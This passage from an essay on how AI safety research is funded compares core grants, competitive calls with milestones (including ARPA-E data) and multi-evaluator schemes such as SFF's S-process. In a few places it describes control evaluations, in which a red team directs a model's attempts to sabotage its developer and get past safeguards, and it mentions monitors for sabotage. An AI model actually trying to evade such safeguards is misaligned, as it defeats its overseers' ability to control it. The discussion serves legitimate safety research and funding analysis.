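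LawZero seems to have the least freedom of the four in how it spends its money. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded this Montreal nonprofit in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would reason about the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on AI systems that do. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the work. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which is a little over C$160 million.

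LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for a larger research team, computing infrastructure in Canada built with two Canadian companies, and an office in Berlin. The ministers who announced the grant also spoke of jobs, national industry and technological sovereignty. If Bengio's team wanted to rent cheaper computers in another country, or decided that a different approach was more promising than Scientist AI, it would presumably have to persuade two governments. The researchers may have a lot of freedom within Scientist AI, but they have less freedom to abandon it than Redwood had to abandon its early projects.

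Core support is also available to much smaller organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applications for general support as well as for research projects and training. Grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grant at the lower end would pay for perhaps one or two people.

### What recipients of core support report

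General philanthropy has much more experience of core support than AI safety has, mostly with charities that provide services or campaign for social causes. Even there, foundations rarely promise it for several years. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit that surveys foundations and their grantees, studied why in *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020). The report drew on about a decade of grantee surveys, along with surveys and interviews of foundation and nonprofit leaders. Only about one grant in eight was general support lasting two years or more. Most foundation leaders thought such grants were effective, and the report found no common obstacle to making them. Leaders tended to say that multiyear core support did not fit their foundation's approach, or that they had not made it a priority. Its rarity therefore does not mean that foundations tried it and were disappointed.

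The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given billions of dollars in unrestricted gifts, usually paying the whole sum at once and asking for very little reporting. The Center followed her grantees over three years, surveying several hundred organisations and interviewing some of their leaders. It published the results between 2022 and 2025 in *Giving Big*, *Emerging Impacts* and *Breaking the Mold*. The median gift was $5 million, compared with a median grant of about $100,000 from foundations in the Center's data.

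Large majorities of recipients said the gift had strengthened their finances and their ability to carry out their mission. Many used part of it to build reserves or raise pay. Most recipients did not expect the "financial cliff" that some funders had feared, in which charities would hire staff with a one-off gift and then be unable to pay them.

Those answers are encouraging about the risk of waste, since a charity that had hired recklessly would probably have noticed within three years. They are much less useful for deciding whether to drop earmarks, because nearly any charity would be in better financial health after receiving 50 times the usual grant. To separate the effect of removing earmarks from the effect of the grant's size, researchers would need to compare Scott's recipients with similar charities that received $5 million for a defined project, and few such charities exist.

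The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme similarly combined several kinds of help. From 2016, Ford committed $1 billion over about five years to roughly 300 organisations working on social justice, or around $3.3 million each. The grants offered five years of largely flexible support, along with money that grantees had to spend on strengthening the institution itself, such as its finances, management or strategy. This earmark meant that BUILD was not pure core support. Ford included it because it had decided that organisations neglected these areas even when they had some freedom.

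The consultancy NIRAS evaluated BUILD for Ford over several years, using grantee surveys, interviews, case studies and grant documents. Its final report in 2022 concluded that grantees had become stronger, more financially resilient and better able to plan and respond to events. The evaluators attributed this to the combination of long grants, flexible money and support for the institution. Their evidence makes a good case for the whole package, but an AI safety funder that offered only flexible money could not tell from it how much of the benefit to expect.

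Both sets of findings also rest largely on what grantees say about themselves. Scott's advisers researched organisations before she gave to them, and Ford selected its grantees too, so many of these organisations might have grown stronger anyway. Gratitude may also have influenced their answers, as may the hope of another grant among Ford's grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had also received a gift from Scott. A charity's leader can reliably report whether it now has six months' reserves, but is much less able to judge whether its clients are better off. Similarly, surveying the director of an AI safety laboratory would hardly help to establish whether its research made AI safer.

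Scott's 2023 open call could provide better evidence. More than 6,000 American charities applied, other applicants and outside panels scored them, and Scott gave $1 million or $2 million to each of 361. Researchers could compare charities that narrowly won a gift with those that narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be similar apart from the money. But this would measure the effect of extra unrestricted money, not of removing an earmark from money a charity would have received anyway. Studies of scientists who receive flexible funding come closer to testing that.

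### Weak teams and teams that get nothing

Critics of core support say that it keeps weak organisations alive, much as the core contract let the invented team carry on after its members quarrelled. When the grant ends, the funder may renew it out of loyalty or because closing an organisation is unpleasant. If a funder pays three years in advance for a laboratory that costs $10 million a year, and the laboratory's work becomes useless after the first year, the remaining $20 million is wasted.

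Supporters reply that core support does not have to be unconditional. A funder can pay annually, as Coefficient Giving appears to be doing with Epoch, and stop if the organisation gets worse. But if the funder can stop paying at any time, a three-year promise gives employees little more security than a one-year grant, and that security was supposed to attract good staff. The funder could instead guarantee a year's notice. In the example, staff would then have a year to find other jobs or funding, and the funder would lose at most $10 million after it noticed the decline, though it would still have to notice it.

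Another objection is that generous support for one team can leave nothing for ten others. The $160 million for Resolution would fund 40 organisations at $2 million a year for two years, the top of the range in Coefficient Giving's governance call. It is also 16 times what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. If even a few of those 40 organisations had ideas that nobody at Resolution would think of, concentrating the money could be a mistake.

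Coefficient Giving says it wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them, and that it will keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to prioritise its most important bets. It also says that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. If that is right, cancelling the grant to Resolution would not produce 40 smaller grants, because somebody would have to find and investigate 40 organisations. Hiring more grant officers or letting others make small grants would do more for the rejected teams. Resolution's own budget for grants to outsiders may help a few of them.

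Competition for staff may matter more to small teams than the money. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution is hiring theorists, engineers and managers at salaries that universities and small nonprofits will struggle to match. Each researcher it hires from an AI company is probably a gain for the field. If it hires someone from a small safety group, the field gains only what that person achieves beyond what they would have achieved by staying. Resolution thinks this gain is large, because its researchers will work closely together and have plenty of computing power. Its future staff list will show where its researchers came from, but not whether they were right to move.

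### Depending on one funder

Core support gives an organisation control over its daily work, but can leave it dependent on one renewal decision. A laboratory with ten project grants from ten funders has to satisfy all of them, but can survive losing any one. With a single large core grant, a laboratory can choose its own research until the money runs low, but may then have to close if the funder does not renew the grant. Its leaders may avoid criticising the funder's views even if no one asks them to.

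Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Epoch has other donors, but Coefficient Giving provided about 96 percent of the money in the donations with stated amounts on Epoch's list. That list leaves out donations under $70,000 and the fees Epoch earns from companies and governments, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income must be lower.

Epoch AI and Resolution both have some protection from funders' influence. Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence before working with a partner, because it wants to say what it believes regardless of who paid for the research. Resolution intends to raise money from several sources once it has shown success. Coefficient Giving has also paid people who disagree with it, such as the winner of its essay contest. But funding a critic once is easier than renewing the grant of an organisation that has spent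 three years arguing that the funder's strategy is wrong. A better test would be what happened to such organisations when their grants ended.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, prefers to rely on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from 2025 and names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI argues that this mixture protects its independence and lets it offer long-term posts, because it can survive a change in one funder's priorities. That is plausible, but FAR.AI does not say how much each funder gave. If Coefficient Giving supplied $25 million of the $30 million, FAR.AI would be almost as exposed as Resolution. Having several funders also means writing several applications and sets of reports, which takes up some of the time that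 core support is supposed to save.

Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025. That was about a fifth of the total across all of Coefficient Giving's causes, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put at over $1 billion. More donors make Coefficient Giving's own budget safer, but they don't give a grantee a second opinion if the same staff choose the grants for every donor.

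Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and many of their shareholders are expected to give large sums to charity. Berger told Smith that this could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if donors spent 10 percent of the new wealth annually. If the companies' shares fell sharply, safety groups could lose funding. Donors who still held shares might also be uncomfortable paying for research that could lower the share price.

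Coefficient Giving's main donors have already faced such a conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any significant returns would go to philanthropy, and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025, when Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation together totalled around $21 billion. The stake was therefore only about 2 percent of what they could give, and they no longer stood to profit from it personally. The new donors may be in a very different position, because many of them will have most of their wealth in a single AI company.

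Government money would avoid this problem, but it brings other pressures. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reports. It started with a reported US$30 million from donors and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic. The money from Canada and Germany could be several times that initial sum. As a nonprofit, LawZero has no shareholders to demand a profit, but that will not protect it if a new government in Ottawa or Berlin loses interest in Scientist AI. Having two government funders helps a little, since one might continue after the other stops.

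## The case for defined projects, written criteria and milestones

Canada and Germany are paying LawZero to build a particular kind of AI system, Scientist AI. If LawZero cannot build it, they will have a clear reason to stop, which is useful to taxpayers even though it is a risk for the project. Supporters of defined projects want funders to have such reasons more often. They think a funder should describe the work it needs, let anyone compete to do it, judge proposals against published criteria and release the money in stages.

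One argument for defined projects is that they can fill gaps in research. Core support pays for whatever good teams want to work on, and their choices may not cover what the field needs. If ten laboratories all prefer to study how models deceive people, ten core grants may leave nobody testing whether AI companies' monitoring systems work. A funder that notices the gap can issue a request for proposals instead of waiting for a team to take an interest.

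Open competition also helps people the funder has never met. Core support goes mostly to organisations with a track record, and Karnofsky's approach allows funding friends. An economist who has never worked on AI has no track record in the field and probably no friends in it, but can still describe a project for the funder to judge.

A stated aim also lets the funder and the researchers see when work has failed, as when the hypothetical team of three researchers had no test set by month eight. Researchers can benefit too, because they know what they must do to get the next payment and can object if the funder refuses it for some other reason.

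### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued a request for proposals on technical AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had considerably more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, from searching for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules to theoretical work on how models learn. Staff starred their eight favourite areas and warned that they would set a high bar for three others. They acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects they already knew, and did not claim to have identified the most important research.

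Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy 300 words, and it aimed to reply within two weeks. If it was interested, it asked for a full proposal and hoped to decide on that within about two months. Newcomers could therefore try with little effort, and staff encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, a single project lasting six months to two years, or a new professor's laboratory. Existing research nonprofits could also ask for general support, so an open competition need not fund only projects.

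A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gave eligibility criteria for the research areas, features that would strengthen a proposal, and examples of suitable projects. One starred area was control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model were trying to sabotage its developer. A blue team of researchers designs the safeguards, and a red team directs the model's attempts to get past them. A proposal had to include a set of safeguards, a strong red team, and realistic, useful tasks that gave the model a chance to do harm. Open Philanthropy especially wanted experiments that the blue team could not win with ordinary security measures alone.

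The invented team could have used this guide to find and correct a weakness in its plan before applying. Its test of whether one model can catch another sabotaging computer code is close to a control evaluation, so the topic fits. But a fixed set of 500 examples might not count as a strong red team, because nobody would be adapting the attacks to beat the detector. A funder without written criteria might have rejected the team without explaining why.

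The criteria did not include a point value for each feature, so staff still had to use judgement to choose between eligible proposals. Open Philanthropy also forecast the $40 million before it had seen the applications, and described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes that funders specify even more, by publishing detailed project plans that applicants compete to carry out. One person replied that people often do better work on their own ideas than on somebody else's, but conceded that AIM, an organisation that matches founders with ideas for new charities, seems to do well with Kim's approach.

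### Sixty projects from more than 800 applications

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a similar competition run by a government body. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and "actionability", and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff then helped them improve their budgets, plans and theory of change (how the work would lead to the intended benefit). Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

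At most 7.5 percent of applicants succeeded, but those who reached the shortlist had about a 60 percent chance. Shortlisting spared some 700 teams the work of writing a full proposal. However, the institute rejected about seven in eight applicants before the most thorough review, when it knew least about their plans.

The Alignment Project's first 60 projects presumably received less than £450,000 each on average. That average would have used up the whole £27 million, and the institute planned another round for the summer of 2026.

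The awards support the claim that open competition brings in newcomers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they will study how giving an AI system a memory, or making it forget, could affect its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. These researchers may be new to AI safety, but they are eminent professors at famous universities, and the institute chose to feature them, so their success is weak evidence of an unknown applicant's chances.

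The projects also vary in how well they would suit payment by milestone. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether a change to one part of a model makes training faster, and a funder could ask for the answer by a certain date. Bergemann and Morris want to build a framework for balancing an AI system's capability against its safety. A funder could check that they had published one, but would find it much harder to judge whether it was good.

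LawZero also won one of the 60 grants. Its project covers two parts of Scientist AI: a way of tracking how trustworthy the system's information is, and a component that proposes hypotheses paired with another that checks them. A funder that doubts an ambitious plan can use a project grant to fund the parts it finds promising.

### Programme directors who can change the plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also supports the Alignment Project, gives individuals much more power. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, one of its programme directors, who wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees. For example, a separate program would check a proof that an AI's plan for balancing an electricity grid stayed within agreed safety limits before the plan took effect. The original design divided the work into mathematical tools,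 machine learning and practical applications, and set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do the machine learning.

An ARIA programme director can redirect or stop work after it has started. If AI companies' models became good enough at writing proofs, a director could decide that a specialist organisation was no longer worth £18 million and spend the money on mathematical tools instead. Under an ordinary grant, the organisation would keep the money and continue the work.

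ARIA copied this approach from American agencies. The United States created the first, now called DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the model at DARPA and at ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. Programme directors come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and stay only a few years. At ARPA-E, a director may spend half of a three-year term designing one programme, which might give ten teams $3 million each. Programmes often have a numerical target. A 2010 programme on energy storage required applicants to show that their technology could cost $100 per kilowatt-hour.

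The director then chooses the projects and oversees them closely. Reviewers' scores are only advice, and about half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by score. The model therefore combines written targets with the personal judgement that Karnofsky wanted. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that these features work best together, so a funder who lets one person pick controversial projects would also need a way to stop those projects. They have not tested this idea, and all four took part in an official review of ARPA-E.

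DARPA's fame is poor evidence for milestones, because the agency relied on broad calls for proposals and good people in the 1960s, when it started the computer network that led to the internet. Two later directors, in the 1970s and the 2000s, emphasised "go/no-go" milestones, which a project must meet to continue. ARPA-E provides better evidence because researchers have studied its internal records.

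### What ARPA-E did when projects fell behind

*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examined how ARPA-E's programme directors changed projects after funding them. Many were uncertain from the start, since directors tended to choose proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, as Goldstein and Kearney found in related work. They had also worked as consultants on the official review, and the National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* includes many of their earlier figures, which cover roughly the agency's first six years.

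The average award was $2.3 million. Every quarter, a director discussed progress with each team and rated its project. Green meant the project was on track, yellow that it had missed milestones but could recover, and red that it had missed major milestones and might not recover. Directors rated projects green in 55 percent of quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent. The table shows what usually happened after each rating.

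| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating was serious but not final. If ARPA-E had automatically ended any project with two red ratings in a row, then by the rates in the table it would have ended about two-thirds of the projects that turned red. About a third of those would otherwise have improved in the following quarter. The law requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, but they can first consider why a team is late, for example, whether its lead researcher fell ill or its battery does not work.

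Directors often treated a missed milestone as a reason to renegotiate. In at least 45 percent of projects, they added or removed a milestone. The true share of projects with changes is probably higher, because the database did not separately record changes to an existing milestone's target or deadline. Directors could lower targets that were too ambitious and raise those that a team met easily. On average, projects gained $200,000 and six months. ARPA-E ended 25 of the projects in the National Academies' data early, and 22 of them finished with a red rating.

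Goldstein and Kearney found that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research results than other projects of similar final size. They conclude that this kind of management, together with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive.

Comparing projects of similar final size matters because smaller projects normally produce less. The result suggests that directors cut the right projects, but the cuts themselves may also have reduced output. A team that planned for three years and had to stop after two might have lost the year in which it meant to publish. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the cut projects with similar struggling projects that directors left alone. The study also measures short-term results,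 while ARPA-E exists to transform energy technology over decades. It is good evidence that an agency can take risks and still limit its losses, but much weaker evidence that this leads to better technology.

An ARPA-E director might have solved both of the invented team's problems. When a new model made the 500 examples obsolete in month five, the director could have agreed on a better milestone with the team at the next quarterly meeting. When the researchers quarrelled, the director would have found out within about three months and could have ended the grant. The researchers would still have had less freedom than under the core contract, because a director might refuse a change even when they were right to want it.

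This method also needs many expert staff. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the quality of an agency's work depends heavily on its directors' talent. ARPA-E had about 15 directors for a budget of around $280 million a year, or roughly $19 million each. At that ratio, Coefficient Giving would need more than 50 to manage the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. The field is already short of grantmakers.

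### A complaint from a rejected applicant

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, published a long attack on how AI safety funders make decisions. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and the smaller Macroscopic Ventures had all turned down his requests for money, and CAIP had run out of money to pay its staff. He therefore had a personal stake in the argument, but also experience that he thought the funders lacked.

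He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Each competition used a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each one. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything the organisers could not count. The organisers then published the scores, so every applicant could see who had won and why.

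He wrote that none of the five AI safety funders used such a system for most of their AI governance grants. He also looked up the backgrounds of their AI grantmaking staff and found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. He relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, which may be incomplete, and he left out people who worked on other causes. One of them, a nuclear security specialist at Longview, had spent a decade at the Carnegie Corporation and could presumably advise his colleagues.

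He argued that this inexperience was especially harmful in AI governance, where funders get too little feedback to learn from their mistakes. Without written criteria, their staff may drift towards familiar work. Most of the staff had backgrounds in research, and he suspected this was why they funded so much research and so little political advocacy. He would let grantmakers overrule the scores, but they would have to explain why in writing.

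The rejection letters he published support his complaint about secrecy. Open Philanthropy told CAIP it had doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record, but did not say how it had assessed them. Open Philanthropy had published six general considerations for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but the letter clearly touched on only some of them. Longview said only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. CAIP could not have worked out from these letters what it would have to do to get funded.

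The letters are much weaker evidence that the funders chose badly, because a grantmaker can have good reasons and still write a vague letter. A rubric would not necessarily have helped CAIP either. The funders would still have had to decide how many points to give for influence in Congress and how many for a useful research paper, and they disagreed with him about exactly that.

He sent the five funders a draft. By his account, they corrected some details but didn't change his main point. Several grantmakers defended their informal methods in conversations with him. One worried about gaming, since an advocacy group could arrange hundreds of useless meetings with congressional officials if a funder gave points for them. He replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurant inspections continue even though owners know what is on the checklist. But inspectors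 know that a clean kitchen makes food safer, and nobody knows nearly as well which meetings or papers make an AI catastrophe less likely, so a longer checklist could measure more of the wrong things.

Several foundations publish formal criteria, so a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was wrong to doubt that any functional fund had them. His better argument was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, and a single rubric could force them to agree on what matters. A critic suggested that each manager could publish their own criteria, which would preserve the disagreement and still help applicants.

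Another of the fund's managers had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A grant that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. The critic answered that if grantmakers cannot estimate even the order of magnitude of a grant's effect, they probably don't know enough to choose between grants. That goes too far, because someone may be able to tell that one team is better than another without knowing how much either will reduce the risk.

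Grantmakers also help shape proposals and look for projects to fund. A former member of Coefficient Giving's governance team has described asking applicants to change their budgets and attaching milestones to the second half of a grant. A score for the original proposal would not account for changes like these. The same person says that Coefficient Giving paused its open call on AI governance partly so that staff could spend more time seeking out grants themselves. That may produce better grants, but it gives less help to applicants the staff don't already know.

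The critic estimated that about $600,000 a year would pay for people to design and explain rubrics for Open Philanthropy's governance grants, which he put at more than $100 million a year. In *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, Kristoffersson suggests a cheaper option, in which funders publish statistics about their scores and let applicants ask for some of their own. He thinks it is worth risking that some people will try to game the scores if the criteria are good proxies for value, because applicants would then improve their projects. The Long-Term Future Fund already scores applications on the same scale as the ARM Fund, so it could send applicants their average score without designing a rubric, though they couldn't learn what to improve from that number alone.

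### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Written criteria and milestones favour work that researchers can describe in advance. A team can easily promise a test set by month eight, but not a new idea, even if the field needs the idea much more.

Azoulay and colleagues accept this limit. They think the American agencies' model suits only missions with quantifiable goals and measurable progress. It would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, poorly because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. Some AI safety research meets these conditions. A funder could ask for a monitor that catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts in an agreed set of trials, though the figure might not hold for a cleverer model. But researchers trying to work out how people could trust an AI system far more intelligent than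 themselves have no numerical target like $100 per kilowatt-hour.

In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and it advised applicants with other options to avoid both areas. But it also wrote that perhaps none of the approaches under discussion would be enough for such systems. If so, it was discouraging many applicants from some of the work that mattered most. This may have been the right choice, because a bad proposal for a new theory can be hard to tell from a good one, and even experts might have struggled to sort through hundreds of them.

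The history of control evaluations suggests that open calls are good at getting more teams to take up an existing idea. Redwood Research developed the method after receiving core support, which gave it the freedom to look for new ideas. By 2025 Open Philanthropy could make the method a favourite topic in an open call and direct applicants to a paper by Greenblatt and his colleagues that explained how to do it. No funder could have written those criteria a few years earlier, because the method did not exist.

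DARPA and ARPA-E keep some money for ideas their programmes did not anticipate. DARPA's offices accept such proposals at any time, while ARPA-E holds an open competition about every three years. According to the National Academies, about 2 percent of the teams that sent ARPA-E a short initial paper for an open competition went on to negotiate an award, compared with about 11 percent in programmes on a set topic. The open competitions attract far more applications for the money available. Open Philanthropy also expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas, but gave priority to proposals within them.

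## The case for spreading the decision among many judges

ARPA-E's open competitions leave room for ideas its staff did not anticipate, but the agency still decides which of them to fund. Supporters of the fourth view would divide that decision among many people and let each of them act without convincing the rest. They argue that the staff of any one office can't see enough of the field to find all its good projects, and that one person who believes in an unusual idea helps it more than a majority who find it acceptable.

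### Thirty to sixty people

A former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is roughly right and funders commit $1 billion in a year, each person would handle an average of $17 million to $33 million. He had regularly seen Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

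80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, reports that other major funders have the same problem. It quotes Muehlhauser as saying that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that if Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Both the guide and the former grantmaker were encouraging readers to take up this work, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so they had reasons to emphasise the shortage.

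Large funders could hire more people, but few candidates have relevant training and funders are cautious about whom they trust with millions of dollars. New staff would also join an office with an existing strategy and set of contacts. Funders could instead use the judgement of people who already work elsewhere in the field.

### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives individuals their own budgets to make grants as they judge best. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It has chosen some regrantors who are well known in the field and others who have fewer connections but seem promising. Manifund thinks many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI laboratories, who know many researchers but until recently had little money to give.

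A regrantor who hears of a promising project can offer it money without persuading a committee, and several regrantors can contribute to the same project. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. The FTX Future Fund had tried regranting on a larger scale before its donor's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

Some of Manifund's early grants were so small that a large foundation might never have considered them. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Becker and another regrantor also gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, then a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year and no previous outside funding. It now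 has five full-time staff.

Manifund picked these examples because they went well, and some of its other successes depended less on regranting. Its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it $2 million. Manifund also claims that its early grant to Timaeus justifies the whole programme, but bases this on how much money Timaeus's work later attracted.

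Manifund defends using part-time grantmakers by arguing that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." This is plausible because people probably start with the projects they know best, but the same reasoning suggests that their tenth $100,000 will be less well spent. It would take about 195 regrantors, each giving the 2025 average, to match the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects one new employee to give away. Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026, which would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with and 20 others $50,000 each, with more for those who choose well. That should help small projects that large funders miss, but it will do little about the hundreds of millions of dollars that are unspent for lack of people to investigate grants.

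### How the S-process works

SFF's S-process, short for "simulation process", gives a group of evaluators much larger sums. Each evaluator reads applications and states how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. The first $100,000 might let a team hire someone it badly needs, while the fifth $100,000 might add little. The evaluators then meet to discuss their differences and revise their figures. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.

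Tallinn, the main donor, makes the same kind of judgement about the evaluators. He states how much he values letting each one allocate more money, and the software simulates where the money would go if he trusted some evaluators more and others less. He can then adjust the final amounts himself.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them merely like, according to its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). In 2025, six evaluators worked in a Main Track, and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. SFF also created a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's values and controlled about a tenth of the money.

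The simulated evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, far more than any of the three tracks. It recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track, though it might have recommended something for MIRI if it had controlled more money. Of the 88 recommendations on SFF's list, 30 drew all their money from a single track. Each track had several members, so some of those 30 may have had more than one supporter.

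The funder's opinion of the judges also matters a great deal, and the twelve people who took part had very unequal influence. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but it recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track, which had twice as many people. The Fairness Track recommended only $1.8 million.

A full round takes months, so SFF also gives some people budgets for speculation grants, which they can make much faster. If the round later recommends money for the same project, SFF counts the speculation grant towards that amount. In 2024 a speculation grant also guaranteed an applicant a full evaluation (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024), so one person's support could get a project in front of all the others.

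In 2025 the evaluators endorsed $6.15 million that speculation grantors had already paid. The grantors had paid another $0.59 million beyond what the evaluators recommended, nearly all of it to four organisations. For example, the Secure AI Project received $520,000 early, but the evaluators later recommended $383,000. Overall, agreement was fairly high, but the $0.59 million seems to leave out speculation grants to projects the evaluators rejected completely, so the real disagreement may have been larger.

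### Two evaluators and three projects

A simplified example shows why taking turns can produce a different result from averaging. Two evaluators, A and B, each have $300,000 to divide among projects X, Y and Z. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first, second and third $100,000 that a project receives, whoever provides it.

| Project | A's values | B's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
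| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 7, 4, 1.5 |
| Y | 7, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 6, 3.5, 1 |
| Z | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to X, which A values at 10. B gives $100,000 to Z, which B values at 9. A now values a second $100,000 for X at 6 and a first $100,000 for Y at 7, so A gives to Y. B gives Z a second $100,000, which B values at 8. A then gives X its second $100,000. B gives Z a third, because B values that at 6 and a second $100,000 for Y at only 4. X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

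If the two evaluators averaged their values instead, they would fund the six sums with the highest averages (7, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3.5), and each project would get $200,000. Taking turns gives Z $100,000 more than this and Y $100,000 less, even though A thinks Z is nearly worthless.

The average values of the chosen projects add up to 29.5 under averaging and 29 under taking turns, so averaging looks slightly better by the evaluators' combined figures. Taking turns is better only if B rates Z highly because of something A has missed. If B has poor judgement about projects like Z, averaging would limit the damage.

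Taking turns has a clear advantage over averaging when people use different scales. If B multiplied every value by ten, B's order of preference would stay the same, so the result of taking turns would too. Under averaging, the exaggeration would raise Z to $300,000 and cut X to $100,000.

SFF's real algorithm is more complicated. Evaluators draw curves instead of choosing three numbers, and they consider far more applicants. The amount each evaluator directs depends on how much Tallinn values their judgement, so their budgets aren't equal or fixed. The simulated evaluator brings back some averaging. In 2025 the algorithm also boosted applicants who agreed to take money as matching pledges.

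### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, helped develop SFF's software. In July 2026 Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, launched a version that many funders can use at once. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators and follow their recommendations.

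When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and the first would give a project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, so they pay $50,000 and $100,000 in total. In the example with X, Y and Z, this rule would give the same result as taking turns, because A and B would each use up their budgets on different things.

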